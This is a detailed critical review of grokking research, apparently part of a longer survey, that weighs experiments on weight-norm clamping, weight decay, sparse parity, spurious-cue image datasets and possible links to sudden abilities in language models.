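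c[(1 − ηλ)θ − ηu] = c(1 − ηλ)[θ − ηu/(1 − ηλ)].

Weight decay shrinks the weight vector at each step, but freezing the norm cancels this. Its only other effect is to make the gradient step 0.1% longer at the standard settings. A network with a frozen norm therefore effectively trains without weight decay, except that the norm of its weights can't grow.

Softmax collapse, the rounding problem that Prieto and colleagues found, may have stopped these networks too. It needs the correct answer's score to lead the others by only about 16, and the paper puts the typical size of a score at around 10,000. If the scores on the training examples are anywhere near that large, ordinary weight decay would help simply by bringing them back within range, which neither of the two failing conditions allows.

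The main limitation is the training time allowed. Power and colleagues' division run took nearly a million steps to generalise without weight decay, so failing to grok within 30,000 steps doesn't show that a network never would.

### Holding the norm at other values

The weight-norm paper supplies the missing comparison. Instead of freezing each network at the norm it happened to have, Truong and colleagues held networks at chosen multiples of 54.6, the norm at which unconstrained networks grokked. This is their norm clamp. The task was addition modulo 59, with 40% of the pairs for training and λ = 1. Matched runs shared the same starting weights and the same training pairs, and the clamp began after memorisation. For each combination of norm and learning rate they trained 16 networks for up to 30,000 steps. These are the median times to grok:

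| Norm held at | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × usual (46.4) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 × usual (54.6) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 × usual (62.8) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 × usual (71.0) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm, though a few at the highest norm had not done so when training ended. In a repeat with 160,000 steps, all of them grokked. At η = 0.001, no network at 1.30 times the usual norm had grokked by step 20,000. The researchers say that in an earlier report, with a shorter training budget, they had concluded from this that the high norm prevented grokking.

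Between 0.85 and 1.15 times the usual norm, the time to grok grows roughly exponentially with the norm, about doubling for each increase of a tenth of the usual norm. A finer sweep with ten levels gave a good exponential fit up to 1.25, but the time at 1.30 was about 30% below the curve. Runs at p = 41, 53, 59 and 71 gave similar exponents, from 7.9 down to 7.1. At p = 31, networks held at 0.85 times their usual norm memorised but did not grok within the budget, so the norm can also be too low.

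The range is too narrow to show that the curve is exponential. A power law, with time proportional to the seventh power of the norm, fits the four medians at η = 0.001 slightly better (R² = 0.995 versus 0.992) and needs no separate explanation for the flattening at the top. Under either fit, a small change in the norm makes a large difference to the delay.

### A pace and not a gate

In the delay law, the delay grows logarithmically with the norm, while in the clamping experiment it grows almost exponentially. These results are compatible because the experiments differ. In free training, the norm soon shrinks after memorisation, so a larger norm at memorisation adds only the extra time needed to shrink it. With the calibration from the first-passage paper, a norm 30% larger at memorisation adds about 1,000 steps. A clamped network has to do all its remaining learning at the larger norm, and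 holding the norm 30% above its usual value adds about 24,000 steps.

If progress towards the Fourier solution adds up from step to step, the clamp data give its speed at each norm. At η = 0.001, a thousand steps take the network about 4% of the way at 1.30 times the usual norm, 25% at the usual norm, and 67% at 0.85 times the usual norm. A network whose norm is free to shrink would then make most of its progress late, when its norm is already low. That would explain why networks grok at similar norms even though grokking doesn't require a particular norm.

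Truong and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, that the norm sets the timescale and is not a threshold. But the result at 1.00 is hard to reconcile with their other two papers, in which the delay ends once the norm has fallen to a critical value. A network placed at that value straight after memorisation should grok almost at once, but it took 4,077 steps, about as long as a free network. The clamp must have begun before step 1,492, since many networks at 0.85 had grokked by then. The networks at 1.00 were therefore held at the supposed threshold for at least about 2,600 steps before they generalised.

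Truong and colleagues use this row only to check that the repeated rescaling does no harm, and it confirms that. The row also suggests that the network spends most of the delay learning at a norm that is already low enough, rather than waiting for the norm to fall.

The clamp also undermines the claim, made in both earlier papers, that a network can grok late only if its norm falls. Starting the clamp may lower the norm once, but the norm then stays constant for thousands of steps while the network moves from memorising to generalising. Lyle and colleagues had already seen networks grok at a fixed norm, so more than one group has found this. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report modular-arithmetic networks that generalised without weight decay while their norm rose. One of those networks was trained to copy the outputs of a network that had already grokked,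 so it is weaker evidence.

The freezing result now looks like an extreme case of the same delay. Those networks memorised at a norm of about 109 and would normally have grokked at about 50, so the freeze held them at roughly 2.2 times the usual value. If the power law carried over, they would need about 250 times as long as usual, or 750,000 steps, and under the exponential they would need more than 20 million. Extending either curve that far, and to a different network, is guesswork, but 30,000 steps were too few to distinguish a very long delay from prevention. The weight-norm paper still describes the freeze as evidence of necessity.

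### Smaller relative steps

If Lyle and colleagues are right that the effective learning rate is what matters, the clamp might be delaying grokking only by making each update smaller relative to the weights. Truong and colleagues reply that raising the learning rate eightfold changes the time to grok only about twofold, whereas varying the norm changes it nineteenfold.

Their factor of two holds only at the upper norms. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.008 speeds up grokking 1.7 times at 1.30 and 1.15, but 3.2 times at the usual norm and 2.5 times at 0.85. The learning rate therefore has a larger effect in the range where free networks grok.

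The reply still holds, because the clamp changes the relative step size very little. The highest norm is 1.53 times the lowest, so if only relative step size mattered, doubling the learning rate would more than compensate. Networks clamped at 1.30 with η = 0.002 take larger relative steps than networks clamped at 1.00 with η = 0.001, but they took 23,168 steps to grok instead of 4,077. Even with η = 0.008, which makes their relative steps six times as large as those of the networks at 1.00, they took four times as long to grok.

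So in this network the norm has some effect besides changing the relative step size, most likely through the size of the scores. An input passes through three weight matrices, so multiplying all the weights by 1.3 multiplies the scores by roughly 1.3³, or 2.2. Kumar and colleagues had already changed the delay by rescaling the output directly.

Pracher and colleagues propose a related mechanism, in which the small error that remains after memorisation drives the growth of new features. Clamping the norm preserves such an error because the scores can't grow without limit, and the error is smaller when the norm is larger. However, their theory is for squared error, and AdamW cancels any uniform change in gradient size, so a smaller error may not slow learning proportionally. In both explanations, the norm is an indirect cause of the delay.

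### Is a low norm just strong weight decay?

Holding the norm down might just be another form of strong regularisation. To check, Truong and colleagues trained networks without clamping the norm, at weight decays from 1 to 8, and plotted the time to grok against the norm at grokking. The networks clamped at low norms fell on the same curve, so the researchers claim a separate effect of clamping only at high norms. They argue that no weight decay takes a network to norms between 63 and 71, where grokking is slow.

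Their own measurements contradict this. The comparison left out weight decays below 1, but they report elsewhere that networks with λ = 0.3 grok at a norm of about 63, close to the 62.8 of the clamp at 1.15. If the time to grok is proportional to 1/λ, an unclamped network at λ = 0.3 would need about 13,600 steps, close to the 13,426 that the clamped networks took.

This is only one comparison, and it assumes a 1/λ rule. At λ = 3 the agreement is rougher, with about 1,400 steps from the rule and 2,000 from the clamp data. Even so, the comparison arguably supports the norm account better than the result the researchers claim. It suggests that weight decay could set the timescale largely through its effect on a network's norm during the plateau, and that the 1/λ rule might follow from this without the norm taking a long time to reach a threshold.

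The algebra of the freeze also applies to the clamp, which supports this reading. Weight decay has almost no influence on a clamped network, so holding the weights at a moderate norm can replace whatever weight decay normally contributes. Changing λ in a clamped run should therefore make almost no difference to the delay, which would be easy to test.

### Rescaling the weights once

Changing the norm once has very little effect on the delay. In the weight-norm paper, Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once after memorisation, bringing the norm to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its usual value at grokking, and then let training continue. The median time to grok stayed within about 15% of the control. Starting from small weights had no lasting effect either, because the norm drifted back to its usual course. But holding the norm at values across the narrower range from 0.90 to 1.15 changed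 the median time to grok by a factor of 7.3.

This result is hard to reconcile with a threshold account, since a network rescaled to 0.70 is already well below the supposed threshold. If the norm instead determines how quickly the network generalises, the effect should be small as long as the norm recovers quickly.

The single rescaling in the freezing experiment is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Multiplying the weights by 0.9 lowers the squared norm by 19%, which should save about 420 steps according to the calibrated first-passage law. The median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 later. The predicted saving lies just outside this interval, but the interval is unreliable because it comes from only three pairs of runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the lack of a speed-up to the direction condition, because multiplying every weight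 by 0.9 doesn't change the direction of the weight vector, which still has to rotate just as far.

### Layer normalisation

Many transformers use layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which shifts and rescales each list of activations to a standard mean and spread. Doubling the weights just before such a layer doubles the activations, but the layer then undoes the change, so the norm of those weights does not affect the size of the scores.

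Truong and colleagues tested when the norm matters in a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm. The total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% as they changed the amount of training data. The norm of the output matrix, which affects the scores because the matrix comes after the last LayerNorm, varied by only 3 to 5%. Clamping any one group of weights had a weak effect. Even holding the output matrix above its usual norm at most about doubled the time to grok, and clamping an earlier group had a similar effect.

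Without LayerNorm, the total norm mattered again, and more than in the network without attention. The usual norm at grokking was about 37. Networks held at 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 and 1.20 times that value took a median of 718, 6,608, 73,966 and 99,920 steps to grok. The delay grows as roughly the 15th power of the norm, twice the exponent for the network without attention. The reported R² of 0.999 comes from only the three lowest norms, and a fit to three points is likely to have a high R². If the norm affects the delay through the size of the scores, we would expect a steeper curve here, because an attention model multiplies more weight matrices together.

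This comparison is the best evidence for the view that the norm matters only where it sets the scale of the output. It also complicates the interpretation of the freezing experiment, because the transformer there did have LayerNorm, so by the later paper's reasoning its total norm should have had little effect on when it grokked. The explanation of Lyle and colleagues is more natural for such a network, since scaling up the weights before a LayerNorm doesn't change the output but does make each update change the weights' direction less.

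Constraining a network's activations instead of its weights gives a less clear result. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), Yıldırım kept a transformer's internal activations at a fixed length. According to Truong and colleagues, this cut the time to grok more than twentyfold, which they attribute to the loss of any difference between the two norms. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) tested such constraints in 960 runs and found that they help only in some combinations. The full method also normalises the output layer, enlarges the scores, starts the network with Fourier features and removes weight decay, so a speed-up from it can't be credited to the norm.

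### Changing weight decay during the plateau

Experimenters can also copy a network in the middle of the plateau and continue training the copies with different weight decays. The copies start with the same weights, so any difference in when they generalise must come from training after the copying.

Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, did this with a two-layer transformer. To decide when to make the copies, Sivasankar tracked how many hidden units in the first layer shared the same dominant frequency. In nine runs on modular addition, this measure reached its threshold 500 to 3,000 steps before the network grokked, with an average lead of about 1,700 steps. The copies then took this many further steps to grok:

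| p | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 3,800 | 2,800 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 97 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 131 | 1,700 | 900 | 600 | Did not grok |

For p = 97 and 131, the delay is nearly proportional to 1/λ up to λ = 3, but the fit is poor for p = 53. Each entry is a single run, and Sivasankar checked accuracy only every 500 steps at p = 97, so the exact factors of two and three are partly luck.

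Sivasankar concluded that the Fourier circuit was already complete when the copies were made, and that weight decay then only had to clear away the memorised table. The paper's figures don't support that. At step 1,000 in the p = 97 run, it still took four frequencies to explain the typical hidden unit, and one was not enough until step 2,500. The total norm fell from 51.9 at the fork to 22.9 at grokking. Weight decay alone would have produced that drop in about 820 steps, but it took 3,000.

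Sivasankar has since withdrawn the causal claim, because the experiment changed the weight decay but not the synchronisation. A reader had also found numerical inconsistencies, such as different synchronisation steps for the same run. The revised paper no longer relies on the results for modular addition or the 1/λ rule, so these forked runs should be treated as weak evidence.

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) applied the same idea in a much larger experiment. They briefly changed the weight decay, restored it, and measured how much earlier or later the network generalised. They tested these temporary changes, which they call pulses, in ten strengths at nearly 24,000 starting points in 70 runs, which gave 239,260 branches. Sixteen of the runs were on modular addition, and the others were on two parity tasks, one of which is to decide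 whether two numbers are both odd or both even.

Early in the plateau, pulses of stronger or weaker weight decay shifted the time of generalisation in no consistent order. Later, while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger weight decay made the network generalise earlier in all three tasks and weaker weight decay made it generalise later, with larger changes having larger effects. The effect outlasted the pulse, as we would expect if a period of faster learning leaves the network closer to generalising.

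Lin and Wang also checked whether a pulse led to a different solution. They took the original network and a branch at the moment each reached the same test accuracy, and measured the test loss at points on the straight line between their weights. After early pulses the loss often rose along the way, so the two solutions lay in separate regions. After late pulses it hardly rose at all. Late in the plateau, then, weight decay mostly changes when the network generalises and not which solution it reaches. (On modular addition, the rise was already small well before the timing effects became orderly.)

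For the task with two numbers, they also tracked the norm of the undisturbed networks. It stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation throughout the plateau, and its small changes were unrelated to when the pulses began to have orderly effects. A large fall in the norm therefore can't explain the delay in those runs. The norm was almost constant during the delay, as it was in the clamped networks, and weight decay could still shorten the delay.

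## Other tasks: sparse parity and images with misleading cues

Truong and Truong propose that grokking is one case of a general move from shortcuts to structured solutions with smaller norms. If so, similar delays should appear in tasks that don't involve circles or waves. The evidence comes from sparse parity, another artificial task, and from photographs with misleading cues.

### Sparse parity

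In sparse parity, each input is a string of n bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The same k positions count every time, but nothing in the input marks them, so the network has to learn which bits to ignore. If positions 1, 2 and 4 count, the input (−1, +1, +1, −1, +1) has the answer (−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1, whatever the other two bits are.

In their delay-law paper, Truong and colleagues trained 15 small networks on this task, with three relevant bits out of 20, 30 or 40. None of them showed a delay:

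| Bits | Delay (steps) | V_mem | Final V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 141 | 231 |
| 30 | 0 | 112 | 220 |
| 40 | −120 | 116 | 202 |

The squared norm was larger at the end than at memorisation in all 15 runs. The researchers count this as a success, because their theorem rules out a delay without norm separation.

This is a weak test. V_mem is supposed to describe a network that has memorised its examples, but these networks could already answer unseen inputs when they reached the training threshold. The table therefore compares two stages of a network that had learned the rule, and does not measure the norm of a memorising one. The prediction also depends on the final norm, which the researchers could measure only after they had seen whether there was a delay. They attribute the result partly to "abundant data", but do not give the number of training examples. Almost any other theory of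 grokking would also predict no delay when a network does not need to memorise.

The task itself doesn't prevent a delay either. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, had already trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on three relevant bits out of 40, using 1,000 examples. There are 9,880 possible sets of three bits, and each example rules out about half of those remaining, so about 14 examples are enough in principle to identify the right set. The networks still memorised first and generalised much later.

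Merrill and colleagues also followed the norm of each hidden unit. After grokking, six or eight units were enough to reproduce the network's answers. The norms of these units began to grow rapidly just before held-out accuracy rose, while those of the other units slowly decayed. The researchers think this selective growth causes the transition, but they did not intervene to test it. The total norm may well have fallen because so many units were shrinking, but the total would have hidden the growth of the few units that came to determine the network's answers.

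In their weight-norm paper, Truong and colleagues also found grokking on sparse parity. Their earlier networks had shown no delay on this task, and we can't tell which change in set-up produced one because the paper doesn't give the number of bits or examples. Changing the learning rate fourfold changed the time to grok about fourfold, but changed the norm at grokking by only about 3%. Stronger weight decay lowered that norm, as it did in modular addition. The norm also shifted with the amount of training data, which it did not do in addition.

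Clamping the norm at a high value slowed the parity networks, but only as much as weaker weight decay that led to the same norm. Truong and colleagues say that modular addition differs because no weight decay reaches the high norms at which clamped networks generalise slowly. They suggest that parity has generalising solutions at many norms, while addition has essentially one solution at one scale. But their addition networks reached one of the clamp's high norms with weight decay at λ = 0.3, so the two tasks may be more alike than the paper claims.

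The parity results show that late generalisation and a regular norm at grokking can occur without Fourier features. Neither paper compares its delay formula with the delays of parity networks that grokked, so the results don't establish that the delay law holds for parity.

### A coloured border

For their main test on images, Truong and Truong used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They put a border four pixels wide around each training image. With probability ρ the border had the colour assigned to the image's class, and otherwise it had a random wrong colour. They trained a six-layer convolutional network for 200 epochs, then tested it on clean images without borders. With a weight decay of 0.1, the results were:

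| ρ | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 10.2% |

Guessing would give 10%. Truong and Truong attribute the decline to a norm gap that widens as the shortcut gets stronger, first delaying the transition and eventually preventing it.

A simpler explanation is that the network needs the picture only to fit training images with a misleading border. At ρ = 0.95, the border indicates the wrong label for one training image in 20, so a network that uses only the border can't fit all its training data. These exceptions become rarer as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 1 there are none, so the network can fit every training label using the border alone.

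The ρ = 1 case matters most for the framework because it is the only one where the shortcut fits the training data perfectly, as the framework assumes. It is also the closest match to modular arithmetic, but the network kept using the shortcut for all 200 epochs despite weight decay. Truong and Truong call this run a "strong negative control", but it looks more like a failed prediction, unless the border solution has the smaller norm or the run was too short.

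They also varied the weight decay at ρ = 0.95:

| λ | What the squared norm did | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | Grew, with almost no later fall | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | Peaked, then fell by up to 22% | 55–58% |
| 0.5–1 | Fell by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The framework predicts that shortcuts persist when weight decay is weak but not when it is intermediate. A caption in the paper does report that clean accuracy peaks at intermediate strengths, but the numbers given in the text are highest for the weakest weight decays.

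The prediction that the delay is proportional to 1/λ also failed. The correlation was −0.43, whereas the theory requires a value close to +1. With only seven values of λ, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance, so the experiment shows no clear relation in either direction.

Truong and Truong nevertheless count five of their six predictions for CIFAR-10 as confirmed. Two of the five have little to do with shortcuts. One is that stronger weight decay shrinks the weights more, and the other is that repeated runs give similar results.

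The results for ResNet-18, a standard image network with 11 million weights, are more favourable. Without normalisation layers, it reached 60.0% on clean images at λ = 0.01, 69.8% at 0.1 and 49.5% at 1. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over a batch of images, it reached 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7%. The intermediate value of λ was best in both cases.

But accuracy did not follow the norm. At λ = 0.1, the squared norm fell by 66% with batch normalisation and by 67% with group normalisation, a different way of rescaling. The two networks' clean accuracies were 78.1% and 50.5% respectively. Truong and Truong conclude that a falling norm is necessary for the transition but not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary looks doubtful, because the batch-normalised network at λ = 0.01 reached 73.9% clean accuracy while its squared norm fell by only 4%.

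### Faces and birds

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of faces. The task was to tell whether a person is smiling, and the misleading cue was blond hair. Truong and Truong report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of hair and expression the network handles worst:

| λ | Final squared norm | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
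| 0.001 | 20,198 | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 2,971 | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| 1 | 546 | 87.0% | 90.2% |

The squared norm varied by a factor of 37, but worst-group accuracy changed by only about two percentage points, and in the opposite direction to the one expected if weight decay removes shortcuts. The paper still lists this ordering as a confirmed prediction. Worst-group accuracy was also close to average accuracy from the start of the comparison, so these networks probably relied little on hair colour as a shortcut to begin with.

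Waterbirds is a harder test, with images of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% at all six weight decays, from 0.0001 to 1. This is far below the 50% that guessing between two classes would give, as we would expect if the networks were classifying the background. At λ = 1 the squared norm fell by 56% during training, but the networks did not move to the structured solution.

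Waterbirds clearly shows that the norm can fall substantially while the model still relies on the shortcut. Training lasted 100 epochs, and a longer run might have ended differently.

### Does a shortcut have the larger norm?

Truong and Truong argue that a shortcut relies entirely on a few features and therefore needs large weights on them, whereas a structured solution uses many small weights. That could be true of a faint cue, but it is much less plausible for the border, which covers 448 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

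Suppose a linear model has two inputs, the border with strength 10 and the shape of the object with strength 1, and has to output 1. Using the border alone takes a weight of 0.1 (squared norm 0.01), while using the shape alone takes a weight of 1 (squared norm 1). The solution with the smallest norm uses both, but gets 99% of its output from the border. In this model, weight decay would strengthen the shortcut of relying on the border.

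Real networks are more complicated, so the question needs measurements. The paper says that its experiments confirm norm ratios from 3 for CelebA to 37 for CIFAR-10. In its results, however, 37 is the CelebA ratio between the norms of networks trained with weight decay λ = 0.001 and λ = 1. The difference in weight decay would make these norms differ even if every network used the same solution.

A better test would be to train one set of networks on borders around plain grey images and another on clean photographs, then compare the norms they need to reach the same scores. Varma and colleagues made a similar comparison for addition.

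### Clean norm separation

Truong and Truong attach an extra condition, clean norm separation, to their timing formula. It requires a function φ of the weights that equals 1 for every shortcut solution and 0 for every structured one. Near the zero-loss set, φ must rise or fall steadily with the squared norm. During training, it must switch from 1 to 0 in much less time than the delay lasts.

They also give each dataset a separation score S, but the definition contains no formula for calculating it:

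| Data | S | Predictions counted as confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | about 1.0 | 6 of 6 |
| CIFAR-10 with borders | 0.5–0.7 | 5 of 6 |
| Waterbirds | about 0.0 | 2 of 6 |
| CelebA | −0.11 | 4 of 6 |

According to the paper, the theory's predictive power declines gradually as S falls. CelebA breaks that pattern because it has the lowest score but more confirmed predictions than Waterbirds. Clean norm separation is one of the six predictions, so the two columns are not independent. The paper also lists clean norm separation as present for CIFAR-10, although it earlier attributes the failure of the 1/λ rule on the same data to its absence.

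As defined, the condition can't be checked before training, because its third part concerns how quickly the network switches. The first two parts require knowing what the shortcut and structured solutions look like. Researchers know this for addition after years of reverse-engineering, but not for photographs of birds. They can therefore always attribute a failed forecast to a lack of clean separation. The condition would be more useful if someone calculated S by a fixed procedure on new datasets and then predicted which of them would follow the timing formula.

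*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), another paper from the same group, tracks the entropy of a network's representation, which is high when the representation spreads over many patterns and low when it concentrates on a few. In a control with 30 runs and matched norms, a collapse in this entropy, rather than growth in the norm, came just before generalisation. Such a measure could show which solution a network is using without assuming that the norm reveals it.

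### Sudden abilities in language models

Some abilities seem to be absent from small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Truong and Truong conjecture that this is grokking in another form. A model can do a task by superficial pattern matching or by a structured method, and it has B training steps in which to move from the first to the second. It acquires the ability if

ln(V_sc/V_st) / γ ≤ B,

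where V_sc and V_st are the squared norms of the shortcut and the structured solution and γ is the contraction rate. If the norm gap shrinks as models grow, the left-hand side drops below B at some critical size, and the ability appears.

The argument uses the paper's reversed order of the two norms. Under that order, the condition holds for every budget and no ability would ever appear late. The argument makes sense once the order is corrected, but it still needs evidence that the gap shrinks with size.

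Truong and Truong have not tested the conjecture, but they derive four predictions from it that others could check on models with 70 million to a billion parameters. The norm ratio should fall as models grow, stronger weight decay should lower the critical size, the norm should peak and then fall before an ability appears, and abilities should appear more sharply where norm separation is clean.

Some evidence of delayed generalisation comes from language models, but it doesn't involve norms. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each input through a few of its many expert subnetworks. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low, and measured generalisation by benchmark scores after light fine-tuning. In mathematics, code, common-sense questions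 and chemistry, scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a good deal of text, and the lag was longer for mathematics and code.

This is a looser kind of grokking than the one in modular arithmetic. The model saw most texts only once, and its loss on a text could fall to a low level before it had seen that text, which is already a form of generalisation. Li and colleagues also show sharp late jumps within groups of benchmark questions, but they grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so the grouping itself produces a jump at that point.

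They then looked for an internal change that accompanied the improvement. After memorisation, related texts followed increasingly similar routes through the experts, and this similarity correlated with benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. These figures come from very few checkpoints. The reported rank correlations are exactly what four to six points with one tie would give, and any two quantities that both rise during training would correlate strongly over such a short series. The researchers measured routing, not weight norms, so the study neither supports nor contradicts the norm account.

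Longer training doesn't always bring late generalisation, either. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes one transformer trained on simple arithmetic for 1.5 million steps. It reached about 98% on additions and subtractions like those in its training data, but stayed at 0% on the held-out combination of 5 and 7. A single run with one held-out combination is weak evidence about larger models, and this paper, too, doesn't report the norm.

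Merrill and colleagues cite the only relevant norm measurement, from earlier work in which the weight norm of Google's language model T5 grew steadily throughout training. That doesn't fit the predicted peak and fall, although nobody compared the growth with when particular abilities appeared.
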